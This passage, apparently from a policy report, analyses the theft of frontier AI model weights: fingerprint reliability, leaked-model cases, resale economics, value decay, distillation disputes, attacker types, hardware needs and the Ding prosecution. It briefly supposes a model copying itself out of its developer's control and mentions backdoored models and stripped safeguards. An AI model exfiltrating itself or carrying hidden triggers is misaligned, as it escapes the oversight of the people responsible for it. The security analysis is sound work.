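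*LiteGuard* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and searches for 100 inputs to which the model and its altered copies respond in a distinctive way. The study checks for false matches much better than KinGuard's does, because it tested 91 versions of the protected model against 100 separately trained models for each of five tasks. A randomly chosen copy scored higher than a randomly chosen unrelated model 80 to 98% of the time, depending on the task. For copies made by distillation on a protein task, this fell to 53%, barely better than chance. The models were also small, built for jobs such as classifying images, and none was a language model.

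### How often an innocent model would match

The simplest answers-only test uses secret questions. Suppose an owner has trained a model to give particular answers to 20 of them, and an unrelated model gives each expected answer 1% of the time. If the questions are independent, the chance that an unrelated model gives at least *k* of the *n* expected answers is

**P(at least k) = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from k to n**

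Here *p* is the chance of a match on one question, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose *j* questions out of *n*. There are 15,504 ways to choose five questions out of 20, so the chance of exactly five matches is 15,504 × 0.01⁵ × 0.99¹⁵, or about 1.33 in a million. The chance of five or more matches is about 1.4 in a million.

| Matches out of 20 | Chance that an unrelated model does at least this well |
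|---|---|
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 1.7% |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 43 in a million |
| 5 | 1.4 in a million |

One match is therefore weak evidence, but five are strong evidence if the owner already suspected a particular model. An owner who put the same questions to all 2.9 million models on Hugging Face would expect about four unrelated models to reach five matches. Requiring six matches would cut the expected number to about 0.1.

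The assumption that the questions are independent is less certain than the arithmetic. If the 20 questions were four groups of five similar ones, and a model that gave one expected answer in a group always gave all five, each question would still match 1% of the time, but the chance of five or more matches would rise to about 4%.

Unrelated models also resemble each other, since developers train them on much of the same public text. Suppose that one unrelated model in ten has learned a pattern that makes it give each expected answer 10% of the time, while the other nine never give them. The average match rate is still 1%, but the chance that a randomly chosen unrelated model reaches five matches is about 0.4%, roughly 3,000 times the original figure.

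An owner can reduce both problems by choosing unrelated questions with arbitrary answers and testing them on many other models first. This test has to be large because the 1% is itself an estimate. If the true rate is 2%, five or more matches occur about 39 times in a million instead of 1.4.

The test can also miss thefts. If further training has left the stolen copy giving only a fifth of the expected answers, it will average four matches and reach five only 37% of the time. Real secret-question methods may do worse. In the EverTracer and KinGuard papers, models marked with a method called Chain & Hash gave 90 to 100% of the expected answers at first and almost none after further training. But those results come from researchers promoting their own alternatives, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge in the EverTracer paper that their results for another rival method differ from those its inventors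 reported.

### Models that people have identified in public

Besides Miqu, three well-known cases involve one developer's model turning out, or seeming, to be based on another's.

| Model | Apparent source | Main clue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-V (2024) | MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 | Outsiders compared the two models | Admitted and withdrawn |
| Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE (2025) | Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B | Similar statistics in the weights | Denied and unresolved |
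| Cursor's Composer 2 (2026) | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 | A model name in network traffic | Admitted and licensed |

The Llama3-V team released its model without crediting MiniCPM and acknowledged the violation after outsiders examined the model, according to Xu and colleagues' survey. MiniCPM's weights were already public, so the team broke the terms of use but did not steal anything secret.

Of the three cases, only Pangu depended heavily on a fingerprint, and it remains unsettled. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI published an analysis of the two models' attention layers, the parts that relate the words of a text to each other. The group measured how widely the weights in each layer were spread and found a correlation of 0.927 between the models. Bin Adil and Aamir write that people argued about this number for days before anyone compared it with the range for unrelated models,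 roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

TMTPost (2025) reports that HonestAGI also pointed to a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's published code. Huawei's laboratory said its model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder notes that an archived copy survives.

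A correlation of 0.927 is a good reason for suspicion, but the range for unrelated models came from the accusers' own paper. *Training Leaves Traces* also warns that similarity alone does not prove one model inherited its weights from another. The copyright notice is even weaker evidence, because a developer can reuse published code without reusing the weights. Bin Adil and Aamir say no neutral party could rerun the numbers during the dispute.

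Cursor presented Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Within hours, a developer examining the program's network traffic found the model's name in plain text, VentureBeat reports. Cursor then confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5 and said that about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from that base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Moonshot said that Cursor had used Kimi through Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor's technical report also names Kimi K2.5 as the base.

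A fingerprint test would probably also have matched Composer 2 to Kimi, but it could not have shown whether Cursor had permission. Somebody who finds a match still has to ask the owner about licences, just as a dealer who recognises a painting has to find out whether the museum sold it. The clue in Cursor's case was a label, which a careful thief would remove.

### When there is nothing to test

Outsiders could examine all of these models because their developers, or in Miqu's case a leaker, had made them available. Even a perfect fingerprint would be useless against a thief who runs stolen weights in private.

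Some text watermarks are a partial exception, because they might let an owner recognise a stolen model from documents the thief published, without access to the model itself. These watermarks are statistical patterns in a model's choice of words. The developer often adds the pattern with separate software, which a thief has no reason to run, but Xu and colleagues also describe methods that train it into the weights, so that a stolen copy would keep producing it. The owner would still need enough text with the pattern intact, and a thief who used the model only for internal research might never publish any.

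## What stolen weights would fetch from a buyer

Buyers refuse a stolen Rembrandt mainly because it would be recognized. That reason hardly applies to stolen weights, since a buyer can run the model privately, where the developer cannot test it. Even so, the thief might get less than he hoped, because every buyer knows the thief can make another copy at almost no cost.

### Selling the same file several times

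Part of what a government would pay for is a lead over its rivals, and each further sale shrinks that lead. Suppose that five governments are interested, that being the only buyer is worth $100 million to any of them, and that each additional buyer takes 40% off the value of every copy. These figures are invented. With n buyers, each copy is worth

**V × (1 − d)ⁿ⁻¹**

where V is the value to a sole buyer and d is the share that each additional buyer takes off.

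| Copies sold | Value of each copy | Total, if buyers know the number in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 2 | $60 million | $120 million |
| 3 | $36 million | $108 million |
| 4 | $22 million | $86 million |
| 5 | $13 million | $65 million |

A thief who could commit to selling only two copies would earn $120 million. But after the first two buyers had paid, he could still sell a third copy for $36 million, and it would cost him nothing to make. The first two buyers can foresee this, so a cautious buyer would offer only $13 million, which is what a copy is worth when all five governments have one. The economist Ronald Coase described a similar problem in 1972 for the sole seller of a durable good, whose customers wait because they expect the price to fall. An art thief doesn't have this problem because he has only one painting to sell.

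The result depends heavily on the 40%. A government that wants the model for watching its own citizens loses nothing when another government buys it too. If d is zero, five sales bring in $500 million, and copying only helps the thief. Rivalry could even raise the price, because a buyer will pay the difference in value between having the model and going without it, and going without is worse once a rival has it.

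Buyers can copy the weights too, so the first sale creates a second seller. The next customer can get the two to compete on price, and since another copy costs neither of them anything, the price could fall to just enough to justify the risk of the deal. A government that wants a lead over its rivals has good reason not to resell, but a criminal who bought the file as an investment doesn't. In the art market, by contrast, another criminal offers little for a stolen Rembrandt because he can't resell it.

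### Models that have already leaked

In October 2022 someone hacked NovelAI, a subscription service for writing stories and generating pictures, and its image model appeared on file-sharing networks. Hobbyists were soon running it at home without a subscription. By most accounts they also blended it into many later anime-style image models.

Meta's language model LLaMA spread in much the same way. Meta began giving it to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later a download link appeared on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but too many people already had the model for that to stop it spreading. Within weeks programmers had adapted it to run on laptops, and others were training new models from it. That July Meta published a successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download. Hobbyists also fine-tuned Miqu-70B, the Mistral model that leaked in January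 2024, and merged it with other models.

Once a free copy is circulating, hardly anyone will pay for the file. A thief who plans several sales therefore depends on every earlier buyer, and everyone who works for them, to keep it private.

These leaks are a poor guide to what a secret buyer would pay, because the people responsible gave the weights away. A private sale to a government would leave no trace on a public website. LLaMA would soon have lost its value anyway, since OpenAI released GPT-4, a far more capable model, less than two weeks after the leak.

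### Showing that the file is genuine

The Tate's conservator could examine a Turner in a hotel room without acquiring it, but a buyer who has fully examined a file of weights already has the file. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this in 1962 as a general difficulty with selling information, because the buyer can't judge what it is worth until he knows it, and by then he has it for free.

The thief could instead let the buyer put questions to the model. If the developer already sells access to it, this proves very little, because a swindler with an ordinary subscription could get the same answers from the developer. A good demonstration also doesn't guarantee that the thief will hand over the same model afterwards.

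Suppose one offer in ten is genuine and the buyer can't tell which. A file that would be worth $100 million if real is worth at most $10 million to him. Some thieves who have the real weights will decide that $10 million is too little for the risk of meeting an undercover agent. When they withdraw, frauds make up a larger share of the remaining offers and the price falls again. The same problem arises in the used-car market when only the seller knows about a car's faults.

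A government would also worry that somebody might have trained the model to misbehave in circumstances the buyer would never think to test, a risk with no real equivalent in art. Banerjee suggests a harmless use of such training, in which developers teach their models to respond to a secret phrase so that they can recognise them later.

### Selling access instead of the file

Selling access to a stolen model avoids most of these problems, since customers can judge the answers they pay for and never receive the file. But the thief would be competing with the developer, and Banerjee expects the thief to lose because the developer has lower costs. The post's one exception is a stolen model that is not yet on sale and offers more ability for the price than anything customers can already buy. Even that advantage would last only until the developer released its own best model, though Banerjee wonders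 in a footnote whether corporate bureaucracy would slow the release.

A developer with lower costs than the thief wouldn't necessarily cut its prices. A developer with sales of $1 billion a month might lose $10 million of them to a thief. If driving the thief out required a 20% price cut for every customer, the developer would give up about $200 million a month to win back $10 million. It would do better to get the thief's service shut down, which requires recognising the stolen model. Banerjee's argument therefore depends less on price competition and more on recognition than it first appears.

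The developer also can't undercut a thief in a country where it does not sell. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, describes a grey market that supplies American models to users in places where the developers have blocked access. A thief could sell to those users too, but would have to compete with the grey-market resellers and with open-weight models. That competition would probably keep prices low.

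The other possibility is a sale to another government. Banerjee's guess of $100 million or more falls between the training costs that RAND cited for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. A buyer who could train an equally good model would not pay much more than the cost of training it, plus something for the time saved, but a buyer who couldn't train one might pay more. Nobody can work out a black-market discount for the weights, because developers of closed models don't sell them and so there is no open-market price for comparison.

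Banerjee also assumes that only countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) would want to buy. That leaves very few buyers, and the richest may be able to steal the weights themselves.

### How fast the value falls

The Stockholm Rembrandt was still worth about $35 million after five years in a closet. Weights would lose most of their value in a fraction of that time. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the price of stolen weights follows that cost, then t years after the theft it is

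**P(t) = P₀ × 13⁻ᵗ**

where P₀ is the price on the day of the theft. Six months divides the price by the square root of 13, about 3.6, which leaves 28%. A year leaves 8%. Each month that the thief spends looking for a buyer costs him about 19% of whatever value remains.

Other estimates differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly price falls of 3.23-fold on AIME 2024 and 24.5-fold on MATH 500, two sets of mathematics problems. It also cites an earlier Epoch AI finding that prices may fall 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

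| Yearly fall in cost | Value left after 3 months | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.23-fold (AIME 2024) | 75% | 56% | 31% | 10% |
| 13-fold (Epoch AI, September 2026) | 53% | 28% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 24.5-fold (MATH 500) | 45% | 20% | 4% | 0.2% |

If a thief hid a $100 million model for as long as the Rembrandt was hidden, the model would then be worth about $270 at the 13-fold rate, or about $284,000 at the slowest rate in the table.

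However, the value of stolen weights probably falls suddenly rather than smoothly. Epoch AI's figure tracks how cheaply people can reach a given score with whatever models are available. While a stolen model is ahead of all others, buyers can't get its abilities elsewhere at any price, so its value may hardly fall. When an equally good open-weight model comes out, the stolen model loses most of its value at once. If so, the formula overstates what a thief would lose from a few weeks' delay and understates the loss from a single rival release.

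After that release, the stolen model may also be more expensive to run than the released one. At the 13-fold rate, the same ability costs about a thirteenth as much after a year. Some of that saving probably comes from cheaper hardware, which would help the stolen model too, but much of it comes from better models. A buyer might then turn down the old weights even if they were free. Most of the uses that could still justify paying for them depend on something particular to that model, such as a developer's trade secrets.

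### What a buyer can download for free

Banerjee says open-weight models are one reason to doubt the $100 million if they are "just a couple months behind the frontier". Whether they are depends on how one measures the gap. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used overall benchmark scores from the firm Artificial Analysis to compare open-weight models with the best closed models that the public can use. He put the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind.

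The gap between open and closed models is wider in cybersecurity, which may interest a government more than general ability does. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), finds that two recent Chinese models perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. It puts the gap at six to ten months through most of 2025.

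The longest estimates of how far open models lag come from tests with secret questions. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, using about 110 results.

| Estimate | Basis | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall scores | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall index, average since January | 4 months |
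| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Developers can tune a model to public questions, intentionally or not, so the private benchmarks are probably a better guide to how a model performs on a buyer's own work. By that measure, a stolen model might keep its edge for most of a year, several times longer than Banerjee's "couple months". But the two kinds of benchmark test different abilities, which could account for some of the difference.

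A small lead over open models can still be worth a lot of money. According to the newsletter Interconnects, many people keep paying for the most capable closed model even as open ones improve, because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. The same progress makes the lead temporary, since few people would pay for last year's best model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

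### Distillation as an alternative to buying

A company that wants a rival's abilities sooner can distil the rival's model instead of buying stolen weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* says distillation can provide powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost, of developing them independently. The companies with the best reasons to distil a frontier model are also among the most likely buyers of stolen weights, so distillation should lower what they would pay a thief.

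The six companies that the NSA, CISA and FBI accused in September 2026 were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024. They described distillation as the core of the companies' strategy and said it significantly shortened their development times and cut their costs. Distilled data still costs money, and the agencies called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out that expense.

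The largest single allegation with a published number came in June 2026, when Anthropic told US lawmakers that Alibaba had used nearly 25,000 fake accounts to send more than 28.8 million queries to Claude models, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*. In February, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of a combined total of more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

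Even on generous assumptions, 28.8 million queries would cost much less than $100 million. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, the total would be 57.6 billion tokens, which would cost about $288,000 to produce at RAND's 2024 running cost of half a cent per thousand tokens. If the exchanges were ten times as long and the customer paid ten times the running cost, the bill would be about $29 million. The company would then have to pay to train its own model on the answers, and would probably end up with a weaker model than the original.

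Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. The ministry also defended distillation as a neutral, common technique that American firms use too, sometimes on Chinese models. That defence leaves open how much distillation the six companies did. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, attributed China's progress to its own technological strength. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose story ABC News published as *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

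Alibaba had not responded to the Chinese newspaper Global Times in June either. The newspaper's article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He called the accusations an attempt to curb China's technological progress.

Researchers outside the companies have also questioned the evidence. In July, before the advisory, American officials accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model this way, and several experts said that proof was lacking (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The advisory added detail, but some of it can't be right. NSA, CISA and FBI list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those two came out in August and September 2025.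 Even if the error is only in the dates, it is a reason to treat the advisory's other details with some care.

American companies disagree about when distillation is wrong. In July, Nvidia's chief executive published a letter, also signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, urging policymakers not to confuse legitimate development methods with unauthorised data acquisition, according to the AI-generated summary of Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). The summary also cites a Chinese compliance specialist who says that neither American nor Chinese law gives distillation a clear, usable definition. If so, distilling a model carries less legal risk than buying stolen files, which gives buyers another reason to offer the thief less.

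Distillation's value as a substitute for stolen weights is hard to judge. According to figures cited by Just Security, a law and policy journal, the United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China has 14%, but Chinese models have trailed American ones by only about seven months on average since 2023. The journal also cites the Brookings Institution's view that large-scale distillation may partly explain the small gap. Good engineering may also explain some of it, and nobody has separated the two effects. American developers can make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts and subtly altering the answers those accounts get, as the agencies recommend. A buyer might pay more for the weights as these defences improve.

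### Models that are not yet on sale

Outsiders can't distil a model that only the developer's staff can use. Estimates of the open-weight lag also count from a closed model's release, so they understate how far ahead an unreleased model is. If open-weight models catch up three to ten months after release, a buyer who gets the weights six months before release has nine to sixteen months before an equally good model is free, rather than the three to ten months they would have if they got the weights on release day.

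A demonstration is also better evidence when the stolen model is unreleased, because a swindler can't fake it with a subscription to the same model. It is most convincing when the model is far better than anything on sale. If the model is only slightly better, the buyer may not be able to tell it from a good public model with careful instructions.

Banerjee's reply that the developer would release its own best model makes sense against a thief who opens a public service, because the service would alert the developer. It is less persuasive for a private sale, because the developer may not know that anything is missing. Even if it knows, it may be holding the model back because of failed safety tests or a shortage of computing power, and a theft would solve neither problem. If the developer does release the model early, customers who can lawfully use it get most of the benefit for a subscription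 fee, and the stolen file loses much of its value.

The price a government would pay depends mainly on how much the model speeds up research. Banerjee imagines one that makes AI research five times as fast. Nine months of research with it would equal 45 months at the old pace, a gain of three years. That speedup is hypothetical, and the gain would be smaller if researchers had to wait for experiments or computing power. But a government that expected a speedup close to that would consider $100 million a low price.

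The buyer might also hope to learn how the developer works. Banerjee thinks a buyer could learn a model's architecture from its weights but little else about the developer's methods, unless the company had trained the model on its internal documents, in which case the buyer could ask the model about them. A reader who commented on the post doubted that models contain much such information. Models that a company builds for its own researchers seem the most likely exception.

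The best buyer for stolen weights would therefore be a government that could use an unreleased model immediately. Such a government has good reason to steal the weights itself or commission the theft, because it would then know where the file came from and would not have to trust a thief's promise that nobody else had bought a copy.

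## Thieves who want to use the weights themselves

A government that steals a model for its own researchers doesn't need to find a buyer or agree on a price. In the thief's sum, it cares about U, the value of using the model, and can ignore how market exclusion affects the chance of a sale and the price.

People pay high prices for famous paintings mostly so they can show them to others and be recognized as their owners. A thief who hides a painting can only enjoy looking at it, and a good reproduction would provide much of that pleasure for a few hundred dollars. A model is valuable mostly for what it does for whoever runs it, and keeping it secret does not reduce that value.

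The art thief who most resembles a private user of weights is Stéphane Breitwieser, a French waiter who took more than 200 works from museums across Europe between 1995 and 2001. He kept them in the attic of his mother's house near Mulhouse, where he lived, and said he stole them because he loved looking at them. Stolen-art registers and auction-house checks never affected him, because they work only when a thief tries to sell. Police in Lucerne arrested him after he returned to a museum where he had stolen a bugle. Better display cases and more guards might have stopped him earlier, since they make theft harder whatever the thief wants. Years later, according to press reports, he drew police attention again by offering a stolen crystal paperweight on eBay.

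Few people would risk prison for a painting they could only look at alone, but many organisations could use a frontier model in private.

### Who might steal weights, and why

RAND's 2024 study of weight security sorted attackers into five categories of "operational capacity" (OC) based on the resources behind a single operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study about protecting research methods, kept the same categories.

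| Category | People | Time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
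| OC5 | 1,000 specialists | Years | Up to $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

The categories rank attackers by their means, largely regardless of motive. OC3 groups together criminal gangs, corporate spies and employees with a grudge, who want different things, because defending against any of them takes a similar investment.

**States** want stolen weights for faster AI research, better intelligence or stronger armed forces, and they can get these without selling the weights. They also have little reason to buy from a thief, because stealing the weights may cost them less. Suppose a state runs OC4 operations at RAND's full budget of $10 million each, and one in five succeeds. Each success then costs $50 million on average, half of the $100 million that Banerjee guessed a government might pay for stolen weights. The success rate is invented, and RAND uses its budgets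 to define categories, not to estimate the cost of stealing weights. But RAND points out that an extra attack costs a well-equipped state much less than the total, because it can reuse its tools and infrastructure.

A state short of money might still sell stolen weights. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations. The country's hackers are best known for stealing cryptocurrency, which is much easier to turn into cash than weights would be.

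A state caught stealing model weights would mainly face diplomatic trouble, as Russia did after the SolarWinds hack, which began in 2019. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, describes how a group thought to work for Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in the company's software updates. About 18,000 organisations installed the updates, and the hackers chose more than 200 of them to spy on. They had about 14 months of undetected access. The United States later imposed sanctions and expelled ten Russian diplomats. Investigators had traced the hackers through the break-in, not through anything Russia did with the information. A fingerprint test would add little against a state that ran a stolen model in private.

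**Rival developers** want a better product or faster research. They don't need to sell the weights, but they would normally want to sell something made with them. If the stolen model were recognized, it could hurt a company more than a spy agency, since a company has customers to lose and assets that a court can seize. A company that kept the model in-house would avoid tests that could identify it, but would have to trust its staff to keep the theft secret. Dozens of engineers might work with the model, and any of them could later take a job with the developer it came from.

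**Criminals** want money, and many would need a sale or a ransom to get it. Others could use the model to write convincing fraudulent messages or find weaknesses in software, and so profit from their victims without a buyer. If someone recognized the model, that would add little to the punishment they already risk. But criminals can also download an open-weight model for free and remove its safeguards, so they would gain only the stolen model's extra ability. That makes a difficult theft less attractive unless the model is much better at something they care about.

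**Insiders** may want money, revenge or to start their own business. They lack a spy agency's resources but already have access, and experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. An insider also has more to fear than most thieves if the stolen weights are recognized, because only a limited number of people can reach the weights, and a watermark that differs from copy to copy could narrow the list of suspects further.

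**People who would publish the weights on principle** want everyone to have the model. They need no buyer, and they want the public to recognise the model, since hardly anyone would be interested in a file of unknown origin. The risk of being identified by the developer could deter them. RAND has no separate category for them, and they could be anyone from a hobbyist to a senior researcher.

A model might also copy itself out of its developer's control, and would then need hardware to run on but no buyer.

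### The hardware for private use

The first requirement is enough memory to hold the weights. AI models normally run on accelerators, chips that do many calculations at once, and each has a limited amount of fast memory. The total needed is roughly

**memory = N × b + working memory**

where N is the number of weights and b is the number of bytes that each one takes up. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each fills a terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 accelerator has 141 gigabytes of memory, so seven of them hold 987 gigabytes, which is slightly too little. Eight hold 1,128, leaving 128 gigabytes for working memory, which is mostly the intermediate results that the model keeps for each conversation.

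| Number of weights | Bytes per weight | Size of the weights | H200s needed before working memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 0.5 | 500 GB | 4 |
| 1 trillion | 1 | 1,000 GB | 8 |
| 1 trillion | 2 | 2,000 GB | 15 |
| 5 trillion | 1 | 5,000 GB | 36 |

Storing each weight in half a byte loses some precision and usually makes the model slightly worse. Developers of closed models rarely say how many weights their models have, so the last row is only an example of a much larger model.

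Eight accelerators fit in one ordinary server. Assuming each costs $3 an hour to rent, the server costs $24 an hour, or about $210,000 a year. An OC3 group could easily afford that. Even an OC2 hacker with a $10,000 budget could rent the server for about 17 days, though he probably couldn't steal the weights.

Serving the public takes far more hardware. Suppose 10 million people use a service every day and each receives 5,000 tokens, for a total of 50 billion tokens a day. If one eight-accelerator server produces 2,000 tokens a second, it produces about 173 million a day. The service would need about 290 servers, or 2,300 accelerators, running at full speed day and night, and more to handle busy hours.

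The most valuable private uses fall between these extremes. A laboratory that wanted to run 1,000 copies of the model at once, each producing 50 tokens a second, would need 25 of the same servers, or 200 accelerators, though real speeds vary a great deal with the model and the length of its tasks. A state or a large technology company could find 200 accelerators in a data centre it already runs, and outsiders would have no obvious way to tell how it was using them.

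### What the files leave out

The weights are of little use without the model's architecture and the software that runs it. In the interview, Nevo calls these "fairly small potatoes" compared with the effort of producing the weights. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because its description is much smaller and more employees need to know it. A thief who can get the weights can therefore probably get the architecture too.

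The missing pieces could matter more for an unreleased model with an unusual design. A file of weights normally shows the size of each table of numbers, but it may not show every step the software should take to combine them. A serious mistake in those steps produces obvious nonsense, but a small one may only make the model a little worse. When Google released its Gemma models in 2024, outside programmers found several errors in the public software for running them, even though Google had published a description of the design. A thief who stole an unreleased model would have no such description, and might not know how well the model was supposed to perform.

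Such problems would delay a rival laboratory's engineers but probably not stop them. They would be a much bigger obstacle to a criminal group with no experience running large models. The thief may also lack the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count this software among the methods that developers may want to protect separately from the weights. A capable stolen model could help the thief write a replacement for it.

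Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that a thief gains different advantages from stealing a model than from stealing the knowledge of how to make one. Somebody with the weights can use the model at once, without more research, though perhaps not if its design is unfamiliar. Somebody with a training method needs computing power, data and skilled engineers to use it, but can then apply it to one model after another. They consider some methods more valuable strategically than any single model. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A state that steals only the weights gets a model that other developers will soon overtake, so it has good reason to try to steal the methods as well.

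### The Linwei Ding case

The best-known American prosecution for stealing AI secrets concerned know-how of this kind rather than model weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*. The documents described Google's AI chips, the networking equipment that connects them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Ding downloaded the documents to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

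While still at Google, Ding was setting up an AI company in China. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. His lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026).

In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions but let the trade-secret convictions stand. He found too little evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, as The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*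 reports.

Each of those convictions carried a maximum of ten years in prison. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). As of October, Ding was appealing his conviction and the Justice Department was appealing to reinstate the espionage counts, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

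On 19 October the State Department also imposed sanctions on Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and on four other Chinese entities, MiraclePlus and three linked to it. MiraclePlus, a startup programme, had given Zhisuan its first funding in return for a share of the business, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the sanctions egregious and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

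According to prosecutors, Ding meant to build a company with the documents, so he didn't need a buyer. But he needed investors, and his statements to them became evidence at the trial. A thief whose government pays for everything would not have to pitch to investors. The sanctions on MiraclePlus may make other investors more careful about whom they fund, though the sanctions came almost three years after Ding left Google. His sentence is a poor guide to how a court would punish someone for stealing a frontier model's weights, since judges have had no such case to decide.

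### How much private use would gain

The largest gain that people claim for private use is faster AI research, such as the fivefold speedup that Banerjee imagined. How close a thief could come to that depends on the time lost to waiting for experiments. If w is the share of time that researchers spend waiting and the model makes everything else s times as fast, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

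**1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ s)**

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The table shows the result for a model that makes everything except the experiments 20 times as fast.

| Share of time spent waiting for experiments | Overall speed of research |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4.2 times as fast |
| 40% | 2.3 times as fast |
| 60% | 1.6 times as fast |

A thief with fewer chips than the developer would probably be in one of the lower rows, because each experiment would take longer or start later. Copies of the model would also compete with the experiments for the same chips. The same weights could therefore speed up the developer's research much more than the thief's. The formula leaves out the possibility that a good model would choose better experiments and so need fewer of them.

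Nevo says that stolen weights might put an attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise be, even though newer models would soon overtake them. A gain of years now seems too long for a model already on sale, since comparable open-weight models appear within three to ten months on most estimates. It is more plausible for an unreleased model, if the thief uses it to improve the next model.

The other claimed gain from stealing the weights is the ability to misuse the model. A developer can monitor how its customers use a model and close the accounts of those who try to do harm, but it cannot monitor someone who runs a stolen copy. Nevo adds that a thief can train away the safeguards built into the model. He worries more about misuse than about competition between countries, because a model that could help someone do something terrible is no less dangerous after a better one comes out.

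That is true of the danger, but less true of what the thief gains. If an open-weight model with the same dangerous ability appears six months later, the theft has brought the danger forward by six months. A model also does not provide everything an attack needs. Someone making a biological weapon would still have to obtain materials and do the laboratory work.

How much those six months matter depends on what the thief uses the model for. A government that wants to read its citizens' messages can keep using an old model for years. A model that finds software flaws is most useful to an attacker before the software's owners have used a similar model to find and fix them.

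## Ransom demands over copied weights

A thief who can't find a buyer for stolen weights, and has no use for them himself, can still demand money from the developer in return for not publishing or selling them. This is called data extortion, and criminals regularly do it with other kinds of copied files. The developer still has its model, so the thief has nothing to give back and can only promise to do nothing with his copy.

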